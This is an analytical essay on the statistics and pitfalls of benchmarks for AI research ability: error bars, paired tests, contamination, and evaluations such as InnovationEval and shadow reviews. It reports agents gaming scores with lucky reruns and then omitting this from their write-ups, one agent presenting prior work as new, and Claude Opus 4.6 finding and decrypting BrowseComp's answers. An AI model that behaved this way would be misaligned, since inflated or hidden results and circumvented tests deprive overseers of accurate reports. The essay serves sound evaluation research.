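Some testers would object that the choice of items adds no error, because OpenAI's score describes how GPT-6 Astra did on these 41 bugs, and nobody drew them at random from a larger set. On this view, the benchmark is the whole population. Qiu uses a correction from survey statistics for such cases. The part of the variance that comes from the choice of items shrinks as the tested share of the pool grows, and when the test includes every item, only the variance from luck between attempts remains.

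The resulting interval can be much narrower. Suppose GPT-6 Astra always solves 27 of the bugs, never solves 4, and solves the other 10 half the time. Its expected score is 32 out of 41, as observed. Only the 10 uncertain bugs make the score vary between runs, so the standard error of a single run is 3.9 points and the 95% range is about 70% to 86%. This range shows where the score would probably fall if OpenAI reran the model on the same bugs, not how the model would do on bugs that OpenAI's researchers meet next month.

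Which interval is right depends on the question. The narrower one is right for checking whether an update to the harness has broken something, or whether a model's score on this test is reliably below OpenAI's indicative threshold. But OpenAI uses that threshold as evidence of how much a model could help its researchers with new work. The 41 bugs then have to represent other bugs too, so the wider interval is the right one.

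A single run also doesn't provide enough information to calculate the narrower interval. With one attempt per bug, the bugs that the model always solves look the same as those it happened to solve this time.

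## When a gain between two models is more than noise

Two models' scores can differ by more than noise even when their error bars overlap, so the common practice of treating overlap as no difference is too strict. Suppose two models score close to 75%, each on its own set of 41 items. Each score has a standard error of 6.8 points, so each 95% interval extends about 13 points either way, and the intervals overlap until the scores are more than 26 points apart. A smaller gap can be convincing because chance would rarely push one score up and the other down by their full margins at once.

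What matters is the standard error of the difference. Because the variances of independent errors add, Miller calculates it as follows:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If each model's score has a standard error of 6.8 points, the standard error of the gap is √(6.8² + 6.8²), or 9.6 points. A gap is significant at the 5% level if two equally able models would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. To be significant here, a gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 19 points. A gap of 22 points is therefore significant even though the 95% error bars overlap. Some charts draw bars of one standard error instead, and those stop overlapping at a gap of about 14 points, so readers can mistake a gap that isn't significant for one that is.

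If the true gap between two models is 19 points, a test will miss it about half the time, because measured gaps scatter around the true one and about half would fall below the 19 points needed for significance. The chance of detecting a real gap is called the test's power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. That requires a true gap of 2.8 standard errors, or about 27 points on 41 items.

| Items per model | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant gap | True gap detected four times in five |
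|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.7 points | 27 points | 38 points |
| 41 | 9.6 points | 19 points | 27 points |
| 140 | 5.2 points | 10 points | 14 points |
| 500 | 2.7 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| 3,300 | 1.1 points | 2 points | 3 points |

*Independent pass-or-fail scores near 75%, one attempt per item.*

Low power also exaggerates the gains that reach significance. If a new model were truly 5 points better, a 41-item test would show a significant gain less than a tenth of the time. Any significant gain it did show would be at least 19 points, almost four times the real one.

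By this calculation, neither of the two gains that OpenAI called meaningful on its debugging test is statistically significant. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 18 points, with a standard error of 10.7, and GPT-6 Astra beat Sol by just under 10, with a standard error of 9.7. Two equally able models would show a gap at least as large as the first about 9% of the time, and at least as large as the second about 32% of the time. But the calculation treats the scores as independent, even though all three models attempted the same 41 bugs.

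### Comparing the models bug by bug

If the 41 bugs happen to be easy, both models score higher and the gap between them hardly changes. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by comparing the models on each item before averaging.

The simplest version for pass-or-fail results is the exact sign test. It ignores the bugs that both models solved or both missed, since these don't show which model is better. If the models are equally able, each remaining bug is equally likely to favour either one. The chance that five bugs all favour the same model is then 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%, and for six it is 3.1%. The smallest gain that brings the two-sided p-value (the chance of a result at least this lopsided between equal models) below 0.05 is therefore six bugs that only the newer model solved, with none that only the older one solved. That is a gain of 15 points on a 41-item test and 30 points on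 a 20-item test.

Every bug that only the older model solved raises the requirement:

| Bugs only the older model solved | Bugs only the newer model must solve | Resulting gain on 41 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 15 points |
| 1 | 8 | 17 points |
| 2 | 10 | 20 points |
| 3 | 12 | 22 points |
| 5 | 15 | 24 points |

GPT-6 Astra solved four more bugs than GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI made one attempt per bug, this gain can't be statistically significant, because even in the most favourable case, where Astra solved everything Sol did plus four others, the p-value would be 0.125. Sol's lead of seven or eight bugs over GPT-5.5 could be significant, but only if GPT-5.5 solved no more than one or two bugs that Sol missed, and OpenAI hasn't published that number.

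The sign test is a poor fit when each item has several attempts or partial credit, because it treats a narrow win on an item like a large one. Testers can instead subtract one model's score from the other's on every item, then divide the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of items to get the standard error of the average difference. Some of the variation in the differences comes from what each model is good at, and the rest is luck. With one attempt per item, luck is often the larger part, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that this is typical of language-model tests. Repeated attempts are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating one score. The paper also reports that averaging over repeated attempts can let testers detect differences several times smaller.

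Miller applies his formula to two models whose pass rates are evenly distributed across items and have a correlation of 0.5, meaning that the models partly agree on which items are hard. On a 198-item test, going from one attempt per item to ten reduces the smallest gain that the test would detect at least four times in five from 13.2 points to 7.5. On 41 items, the same assumptions give about 29 points with one attempt, 17 with ten and 15 with an unlimited number.

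Pairing also means that no single error bar for a model on a leaderboard works for every comparison. Two versions of the same model may fail on nearly the same items, so a small gap between them can be significant, while an equal gap between models from different companies may not be.

### How many items a small gain requires

Detecting a 3-point gain is far beyond any of the research benchmarks described so far. Without pairing, the number of items each model must attempt is

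n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ (gain)²

This comes to about 3,300 for pass rates near 75% and a gain of 0.03. The 0.84 is the extra margin, in standard errors, that raises the power from 50% to 80%.

Miller calculates that a paired test of the same gain needs 969 items, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. He assumes that luck plays no part in the score on each item. Testers can remove luck from some multiple-choice tests by scoring the model on the probability it gives to the right answer, but an agent that works for hours gives no such probability. With one attempt per item and otherwise the same assumptions, the number rises to about 3,900, so most of the reduction in his example comes from removing luck. (The number exceeds 3,300 because Miller's models average 50%, where results vary more than at 75%.)

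### A 2.3-point lead on RSI Bench

RSI Bench gives graded scores, so the precision of a comparison between two models depends on how much the gap between them varies from task to task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 29.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4 over the same 45 tasks. Yi and Gosai do not report the task-by-task differences in their announcement. If we assume those differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the 2.3-point lead would be 20 ÷ √45, or 3.0 points. The 95% interval would run from a 3.5-point lead for Claude Fable 5.2 to an 8.1-point lead for GPT-6.2 Astra.

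The lead would be significant only if the standard deviation were below about 8 points, which seems unlikely on a scale from −100 to 100 with three attempts per task. Scoring −100 instead of 0 in all three attempts at a single task would lower a model's overall average by 2.2 points, nearly the whole lead.

Yi and Gosai also cite the rise from GPT-6 Astra's 24.9 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 29.7, about a month apart by their account, as a sign that capability is improving quickly. Under the same assumption, this 4.8-point gain is 1.6 standard errors, which is suggestive but not significant. It would be significant if the task-by-task differences had a standard deviation below about 16 points, which is more plausible for two closely related models.

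### False gains that a significance test cannot catch

A significance test accounts for chance, but a comparison can also be unfair in ways that more items would not fix. For example, the items may have been chosen because the older model failed them.

Suppose a builder has 100 bugs and two equally able models. Both solve the same 40 bugs, each solves 20 that the other misses, and 20 defeat them both, so each model solves 60. The builder wants a hard test and keeps only the 40 bugs that the older model missed:

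| | All 100 bugs | The 40 bugs the older model missed |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 0% |
| Newer model | 60% | 50% |

The newer model appears to be 50 points better. In a sign test, 20 bugs would favour it and none would favour the older model, giving a p-value of about one in 500,000. If the builder had instead kept the bugs that the newer model missed, the older one would have led by the same margin. Running the older model again would not remove this bias, because it cannot solve these bugs. If some of its failures were bad luck, a second run would recover part of its score and remove only part of the bias.

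OpenAI acknowledges this effect in the safety tests in the GPT-6 Astra card. It built one set of conversations around cases that its existing models handled poorly. It also used attacks designed to defeat earlier models, and it calls those models' lower scores "expected". For the debugging test, OpenAI mentions only how long the bugs took researchers, and choosing bugs that way would be fair. On RSI Bench, four frontier agents try each task before it is accepted, and reviewers then check that it is still hard for frontier models. If the reviewers reject tasks that those four agents do well on, models released later have a small advantage over the four agents.

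Dropping items that every model solves is less harmful. If two models differ by 5 items out of 100, removing 50 that both solve increases the gap from 5 percentage points to 10. The models still disagree on the same items, so the sign test gives the same result.

Developers can also produce a false gain by reporting only the best of many results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 announcement has about 40 rows of test scores. If two equally able models took 40 independent tests, the newer one would have a 64% chance of a significant lead on at least one. OpenAI published all the rows, so readers can count those where the older model scored higher, but a headline that picks out the largest gain leaves out the rest. The usual remedies are to name the main test in advance or to divide the 5% significance limit by the number of tests. With four tests, the limit would be 1.25%, and a sign test would need at least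 eight bugs in the newer model's favour instead of six.

The same problem can arise within a single test. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores as "the maximum at any effort" and lists 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that this score came from the "high" effort setting, while the "max", "xhigh" and "medium" settings scored 98.4% to 98.6% with the same harness. Choosing the best setting hardly matters there, but it can on a small test. If luck gives each run a standard error of 3.9 points, the best of five equally good settings will score about 4.5 points too high on average. Most of this bias cancels out if both models have five tries, but not if the older model has only one.

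### Changed settings and old scores

Extra effort can also produce a real gain without a better model. With ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum. Comparing one model at medium effort with another at maximum could therefore show a 24-point gain even if the two models were identical.

OpenAI runs its capability tests at maximum effort to estimate the upper limit of what a model can do. This makes sense for safety decisions, but the maximum may change between generations. GPT-5.6 has a "max" setting that allows more reasoning than "xhigh". If the previous model stopped at "xhigh", part of any gain would come from longer reasoning. That part should count when estimating what users can now do, but not when comparing two models given the same resources.

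A new harness has a similar effect. OpenAI's announcement compares GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, achieved with the company's own harness, with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't say which harness Sol used. If Sol used the standard harness, about 37 of the 92 points gained came from the change of harness. The gain is very large either way, but a harness effect of that size could account for all of a smaller gain.

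The simplest precaution is to run the older model again alongside the new one. OpenAI did this for several tests between July and September 2026, and the older model's scores moved considerably:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-5.6 Sol, September | GPT-6 Astra | Gain over July score | Gain over September score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeneBench Pro | 28.7% | 32.3% | 37.1% | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 79.1% | 85.4% | 14.2 | 6.3 |
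| ExploitBench | 73.5% | 78.5% | 100% | 26.5 | 21.5 |
| ExploitGym | 33.7% | 30.3% | 42.4% | 8.7 | 12.1 |

These tests cover genomics and cybersecurity, but the lesson also applies to research benchmarks. On SEC-Bench Pro, more than half of the apparent gain over the July score disappears in the September comparison, which came after OpenAI had improved the test's grader. On ExploitGym, a comparison with the old score would have understated the gain. OpenAI had switched to a newer version of the test and replaced a time limit with a limit on how much text the model could produce.

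One name can also refer to more than one model. OpenAI released one GPT-5.6 Sol in July and another in August, and kept both in use in different products. The GPT-6 Astra card warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones tested at launch.

Testers can check their whole procedure by comparing a model with itself. If the procedure often finds a significant difference between two samples from the same model, its error bars are too narrow. *evalci (2026)*, which presents software for comparing test results, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models (2026)* includes such a null test in its method.

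The same paper cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical testing software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, two equally able models would appear to differ significantly 24% to 43% of the time, instead of 5%.

### Pooling several benchmarks

Averaging results across several small benchmarks can make a gain easier to distinguish from noise. Suppose four benchmarks each show a 5-point gain with a standard error of 5 points. None of these gains is statistically significant alone. The average gain is also 5 points, but if the errors are independent, its standard error is only 2.5 points, which makes it significant.

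OpenAI has a composite of this kind, the RSI Index. In its July announcement, OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 a score of 41.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57.9%, a gain of 16.2 points. It lists four of its self-improvement tests alongside the index:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | 50% | 50.8% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| KernelGen 1P (low-level code for OpenAI's hardware) | 29.3% | 22.4% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
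| NanoGPT | 2.65% | 1.66% | 14.5% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8% | 29.6% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| **RSI Index** | **41.7%** | **41.9%** | **56.3%** | **57.9%** |

Sol beats GPT-5.5 on all four tests, by 7 to 32 points, which makes it much harder to attribute the gain to lucky guesses on a few bugs. The index summarises the results fairly well for this pair of models.

The index is less helpful for the other comparisons. Terra, a smaller and cheaper model, beats Sol on NanoGPT and PostTrainBench Lite, the two tests that involve training language models. Sol's index is still slightly higher than Terra's, mainly because Sol leads by 12 points in writing low-level code. Luna's index is 0.2 points above GPT-5.5's, although Luna is worse on three of the four tests and less than a point better on the fourth.

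OpenAI does not give a formula or weights with these results. A plain average of the four scores would be 47.3% for Sol and 30.2% for GPT-5.5, so the index must involve something else, such as unequal weights, rescaled scores or additional tests. The choice of formula matters because a plain average would put GPT-5.5 four points ahead of Luna. It also affects how precise the index is, since NanoGPT is a single training problem and giving it a quarter of the weight would make it count as much as all 41 bugs together.

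Averaging also does not remove an error that the tests share. If the newer model ran at higher effort on all four tests and gained 5 points on each as a result, the average would also rise by 5 points. Because the average has a narrower error bar than a single test, the false gain would look more certain.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many more tests. Its statistical model estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark. This allows comparisons between models that took different sets of tests, and a gain on a hard benchmark can count even when easier ones are saturated. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on the software engineering version of the index, Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6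 Astra by 167 to 164. Astra's record score of 170 in mathematics helped lift its overall score. The overall ranking could therefore mislead someone who wanted to know which model would be more useful for writing training code.

OpenAI has since adopted its own version of the index. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index" among the contents of the November system card. A company can include private tests in such an index, which adds data but makes the result harder for outsiders to reproduce.

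### Small steps and longer trends

A gain that is not significant may still be real. The unpaired 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's 10-point lead over Sol in debugging runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 29, so the result is compatible with both no improvement and a very large one.

To show that a model has *not* improved much, testers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance how large a gain would matter, say 5 points, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the gain lies below it. A 41-item test can't meet that 5-point threshold, because even if two models had identical scores, the interval would extend 19 points either way. Bringing that margin down to 5 points would take about 580 items per model. A developer who treats "no significant improvement" on a small test as evidence that a new model is no more dangerous than the last is therefore relying on a test too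 small to rule out a gain that matters.

Several small gains can be convincing when combined. On the debugging test, neither of the latest two gains is significant in the unpaired calculation, but across both, the score rose from 50% for GPT-5.5 to 78% for GPT-6 Astra. This 28-point rise is 2.8 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. The conclusion assumes that OpenAI kept the bugs, grading and test settings the same from April to September, but OpenAI has not said that it did.

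With more than two models, a fitted trend line uses all the scores instead of only the first and last. Suppose six models take a 41-item test in order of release, and each scores 4 points higher than the one before. Each step is 0.4 standard errors, but the slope of a line through all six scores is about 2.5 standard errors above zero. The upward trend is therefore clear even though no single release is distinguishable from its predecessor. This method requires keeping a test unchanged for several generations of models, and developers often retire or revise tests long before that.

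Evaluators can also use a trend when a measurement fails, as METR partly did with the long-term trend in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reasonable if the model continues the trend, but it gives little protection against a model that departs from it.

Developers who compare each new model only with the previous one may also overlook the total gain across several models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raises this concern about Anthropic's biological tests, where results improved modestly across the tests and the company again found that the model had not crossed the next threshold. He writes that "the frog continues to boil" and asks what score would have triggered the threshold. Developers could address part of the problem by keeping one old model as a fixed reference and stating in advance what total gain would prompt a fuller review. A small step can be enough to change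 a safety rating. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement but did not give GPT-6 Astra that rating, although the newer model is only 4.8 points ahead on RSI Bench.

### What a report should publish

For a pass-or-fail test, four numbers are enough for anyone to run the sign test. The following counts are invented but match the published totals for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, 28 and 32 out of 41:

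| | Newer model solved | Newer model missed |
|---|---|---|
| Older model solved | 26 | 2 |
| Older model missed | 6 | 7 |

From these counts, a reader could calculate the gain of 9.8 points, its paired standard error of 6.8, its 95% interval of −4 to +23, and the correlation of 0.53 between the two models' results. Miller recommends publishing these figures for every pair of models compared in a report. The exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.29. If items allow partial credit or are attempted several times, readers would need a table of both models' scores on every item. The table can use arbitrary labels to keep the items private.

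Readers also need some information about how the developer made the comparison:

- the number of items and of attempts per item, and any grouping of items, such as several tasks from one paper
- how the builders chose the items, and whether any model's failures influenced the choice
- the exact version, harness, effort setting and computing budget for each model, with the date of each run
- a new run of the older model under the current settings, and the result of comparing one model with itself
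- every benchmark the developer ran, including those that showed no gain, and which one it had named in advance as the main test
- the formula and weights of any composite index, with the score and error bar for each part

Only the extra runs would cost much, because a developer already has the rest. For the debugging test, OpenAI could publish the four counts without revealing any of its code.

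## Leaked answers, hindsight and tests on unseen discoveries

Even a complete table of results cannot show whether the newer model had already seen the answers. Suppose the team in the invented data-bug example had published an account of the bug. A model trained on that account could name the faulty program without opening a log file. A model that had never seen the account might still have an advantage over the team, because libraries released since then might warn users to save their place in the data, so the model would check for this early. The test itself also reveals to every model that the problem has a cause, that the evidence is in the files provided, and that somebody has found the cause, none of which the team knew during its four days of searching.

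Only a leaked answer is contamination in the strict sense, because it lets a model pass an item without the ability the item is meant to test. Knowledge from later work, unlike a leaked answer, also helps with new bugs, so it is part of the model's real ability. But it makes the comparison with the original researchers unfair, since a bug that took four days in 2024 might take a well-read engineer an afternoon in 2026. A revealing task statement makes the problem easier for every model, whatever its training data, so it raises scores without necessarily favouring the newer model.

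OpenAI found a clear case of contamination in SWE-bench Verified, the public coding test it later stopped using. 虎嗅网's *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes an item that a model could pass only by adding a parameter with a particular name, which appeared in neither the task description nor the code. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to a similar parameter from a later version of the code, and the model added it and passed. OpenAI then used another AI system to test several models for knowledge of the test's items, and found traces of memorisation in its own models as well as in Claude and Gemini Flash. Some models reproduced an item's identification number from memory.

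### How a later cutoff can look like progress

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Suppose two models are tested on a benchmark of 40 problems from papers published in 2025, ten from each quarter. The older model's cutoff is in March 2025 and the newer one's is in December. Each model solves 60% of the problems whose solutions were in its training data and 30% of the others.

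| | 10 problems from January to March | 30 problems from April to December | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Newer model | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The newer model gains 22.5 points without being any better at research. A paired comparison would make the false conclusion that it is better look stronger. If the newer model solved nine problems that the older one missed, and missed none that the older one solved, the sign test would give a p-value of 0.004.

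Splitting the problems by date shows the error, because the two models do equally well on the ten problems that were in both models' training data. Problems published after both cutoffs would make a better comparison, since they test ability instead of memory, but this benchmark has none. Later knowledge can have a similar effect even if a developer filters every answer out of the training data. Training data that runs through 2025 covers more methods and common mistakes than data that stops in March, so the old problems become easier for the model trained on it. That gain is useful to someone who wants help with current work, but it does not show better research judgement.

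### Four defences and their limits

ResearchGym, a test built from five papers with their methods withheld, combines several defences. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers from 2025 conferences because they had probably appeared after the cutoffs of widely used models. However, a paper can be available long before its conference. Three of the five papers come from ICLR, which posts submissions online about half a year before it meets.

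This defence also stops working once newer models may have been trained on the papers. Garikaparthi and colleagues tested two newer systems, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, whose models came out after all five papers were public. Codex averaged 62% of the human methods' scores, against 39% for the GPT-5 agent. Codex may have been better at research, but it also had a different harness, twice the initial time and money, and perhaps training data that included the papers. Claude Code averaged only 24%, so a late release date did not guarantee a high score.

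Testers can also get the cutoff wrong. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a forum post, describes a test in which models complete experiments from partly masked papers. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers acknowledged reporting incorrect cutoff dates. To check for memorisation, the researchers had asked each model whether it recognised the paper. This check fails if a model remembers the content but not its source, or does not report recognising it. A commenter used a more demanding check, asking for details that would be hard to guess. Fable recalled that an experimental model in the commenter's own paper wrote type hints, a kind of label in code, during tests but not in deployment. Questions about the disputed paper produced only reasonable guesses.

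Blocking web pages helps stop agents from looking up answers during the test. ResearchGym blocks 160 addresses, including project pages, code repositories and copies of the papers on mirror sites. But a blocklist covers only the pages its builders know about, and the agents could also follow citations and download papers through Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. The date limit on web search would not by itself prevent this. Strong agents look for other ways to get the answers when ordinary work fails. According to 虎嗅网, Claude Opus 4.6 ran hundreds of searches in 12 languages on one question in BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts, then considered whether it was taking a benchmark, and found and decrypted the answers to all 1,266 questions.

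A tester can instead search an agent's code and records for the known method. Searching only for the method's name misses agents that use the idea under another name, but searching for the idea can flag honest work. On ResearchGym's time-series task, the withheld method, TIMING, is a variant of Integrated Gradients, an established way of explaining a model's predictions. So were four of the five agent methods that Garikaparthi and colleagues compared. This resemblance need not mean that the agents had seen TIMING, because the researchers found a similarly narrow range of methods on every task and attribute it partly to the older methods in the code that the agents received. On the task about learning new categories, more than 20 runs all followed one template. The starting code can therefore lead agents toward methods like the withheld one even after the builders have removed the answer.

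Private items, like OpenAI's 41 bugs, keep the answers off the web but prevent outsiders from checking the test. Sherburn (2026) also keeps the *TasteVal* tasks private, but wrote eight new research problems instead of reusing old ones. A new problem has no published solution for a model to remember, although the builder has to pay experts to find out how well people can do, and Sherburn recruited 24 of them.

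### InnovationEval and one unseen discovery

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, released in October 2026, tests whether an agent can match a discovery that appeared after its training. The discovery, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), is a method for post-training language models. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduced it in January 2026.

In reinforcement learning for code and maths, a model usually attempts a problem and receives a single number, such as 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. This number does not show which of several hundred words and symbols caused the failure. The computer that ran the program often also produces a useful message, such as that line 12 tried to read past the end of a list. SDPO shows the model this message and uses the model's improved predictions as a teacher. Where the model would have written something different after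 seeing the message, training moves it towards making that choice without the message. The model therefore gets a correction at each step without needing a stronger model to supply it.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Each agent had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. It had to come up with the idea, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop. Epoch then divided each agent's improvement over the baseline by SDPO's improvement.

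On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and part of it fell outside the task's rules. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the permitted part, the figure dropped to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

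Both agents nevertheless overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from whichever scored well by chance. Transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, although those mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. A laboratory using these agents would have to check every result, losing part of the time saved.

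The SDPO paper served as an unseen discovery for less than nine months. Before Epoch finished its report, developers released models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra then got the highest score. It built its method from a partial reimplementation of SDPO without mentioning the original, but its records show it searched the starting code for "SDPO". Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorisation. Anyone who compared only the scores of Sol and Astra would have seen a gain in research ability, though the two models were in effect taking different tests.

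Models that remembered the paper still did not match its original result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Similarly, in ResearchGym, no run given a hint about the withheld method beat the baseline.

With one target paper, InnovationEval can show only that two agents did not match one discovery under these conditions. It cannot give a success rate. A model that could match 95% of comparable papers would still fail on a randomly chosen one 5% of the time, so by the usual standard one failure does not rule out even that rate. Choosing a successful paper as the target also makes the test hard. Many researchers were trying to improve post-training before January 2026, and most did not discover SDPO. To know how poor 15% is, Epoch would have to give the same code and 3,000 GPU-hours to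 several human researchers who had not read the paper and measure how much of the gain they achieved.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI R&D, but add that progress has been exceptionally fast. The failures count against the claim that these two agents could reliably carry out a research project alone. They are weak evidence about how far away automation is, because a single paper cannot show a trend and both models already have successors.

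### Research graded by the original authors

InnovationEval measures a discovery by one score, but many research questions have no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the agents' work as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Because the findings were not yet public, an agent could use the whole web without finding the answer.

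One question was whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when such a model became less accurate on new data, without knowing the correct answers for that data.

In each main run, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for GPUs. It had five days, and the researchers later added a sixth so it could carry out improvements it had proposed.

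The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personality paper got 2 and the alarm paper got 1. Twelve collaborators had made predictions beforehand, and their median estimate of the chance of a weak accept or better was 30%.

The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken GPU machines and wrote scripts to reproduce their results, although nine of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

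The agents went wrong after those first ideas. The agent working on personality planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and then argued that no alarm of the required kind could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the human paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". When an AI reviewer repeatedly gave them poor marks, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

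Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, these agents did not inflate their results. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and five times the main agent caught a helper agent misreporting something. The difference may come from the task, because lucky reruns can help an agent raise a score more than they help it satisfy a critical reviewer. The researchers had also told the main agent to double-check its helpers.

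The study comprises only five runs. Two were pilots without extended reasoning, and one was a check with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, using only the alarm question. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced no new contribution, although it tested its ideas on data that had changed in the real world. By the same calculation as before, two rejections are compatible with an acceptance rate as high as 78%, but that calculation ignores the scores, which were low enough to make a rate anywhere near 78% implausible for these agents.

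Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI R&D. If Epoch used the same restricted model, Fable 5's failure in InnovationEval is poor evidence of what an unrestricted version inside Anthropic could do.

The graders may also have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had spent months on their own answers. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers and favoured those that resembled their own. Those scientists worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, but machine-learning researchers may well do the same. But bias is unlikely to explain the whole result. AI reviewers that saw only the finished papers raised many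 of the same objections, such as that the examples were hand-picked, and both papers broke the conference's page limit. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that they may be biased too, because some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

Blind review would remove some of these biases but add noise. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same submissions disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones.

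Other recent evidence is more favourable to AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that the agent-written drafts its authors checked were "not obviously worse than an average paper" in the same fields. That is a lower standard than acceptance at a leading conference, so the two findings are compatible. Sherburn tested experimental judgement separately from coding by having each model design experiments that the same coding agent carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts and reached the same scores with 2.3 times less computing (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 is newer than the Opus 4.8 that Kirgis and colleagues used, and Sherburn's problems came with a score to improve, so an agent could see when an approach was failing. The poor judgement in the shadow evaluations may therefore have been specific to an older model, to questions without a score, or to both.

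### How much knowledge a fair test should remove

Human researchers also build on known results. SDPO's inventors knew the earlier work on reinforcement learning and on distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, and their method is still a discovery. A test that tried to remove all prior knowledge would hold models to a standard that no person meets.

This is a good argument for letting models use earlier work, but a leaked answer is still a problem. A reasonable rule is that the model may know whatever the original researchers could have known before they found the solution. These are also the conditions of future research, where the existing literature is available but the answer is not. The shadow evaluations come close to this rule because the agents could search the web, but the findings were unpublished. InnovationEval was stricter because it cut off the web, though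 the models had already learned much of the earlier literature in training.

The task statement should follow the same rule, but even the shadow evaluations contained a hint. Their writers tried not to point to promising solutions, yet the alarm question listed four properties of the table-reading models, with the comment that a detector ignoring them was "leaving signal on the table". The human researchers may have needed weeks to learn which properties mattered. The agent failed even with this help, which makes its failure more telling, though a success would have been less impressive.

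Copying is harder to judge. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have adapted earlier methods, and people publish useful papers that do the same. If its adaptation had matched SDPO's full gain at the same speed, a laboratory would have been glad of it. The objection to Sol's work is that the gain was small and the write-up presented old ideas as new.

Testers can also measure how much the missing knowledge matters by running the same model with and without the paper. If an agent achieved 15% of the human gain without the paper and 60% with it, lacking the idea would account for 45 points of the 85-point shortfall and execution for the other 40. This comparison works only if the model wasn't trained on the paper, so testers have to run both versions before the next training cutoff passes.

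## Using scores on past problems to predict research automation

GPT-6 Astra's debugging score shows that it can explain about 32 of 41 old bugs. Concluding from this that AI systems will soon do most AI R&D requires four more assumptions: that the bugs resemble research tasks in general, that a model that can do single tasks can also carry out a whole project, that faster projects speed up the whole laboratory, and that next year's research will need the same abilities as last year's. Any of these could be false even if the score is exact.

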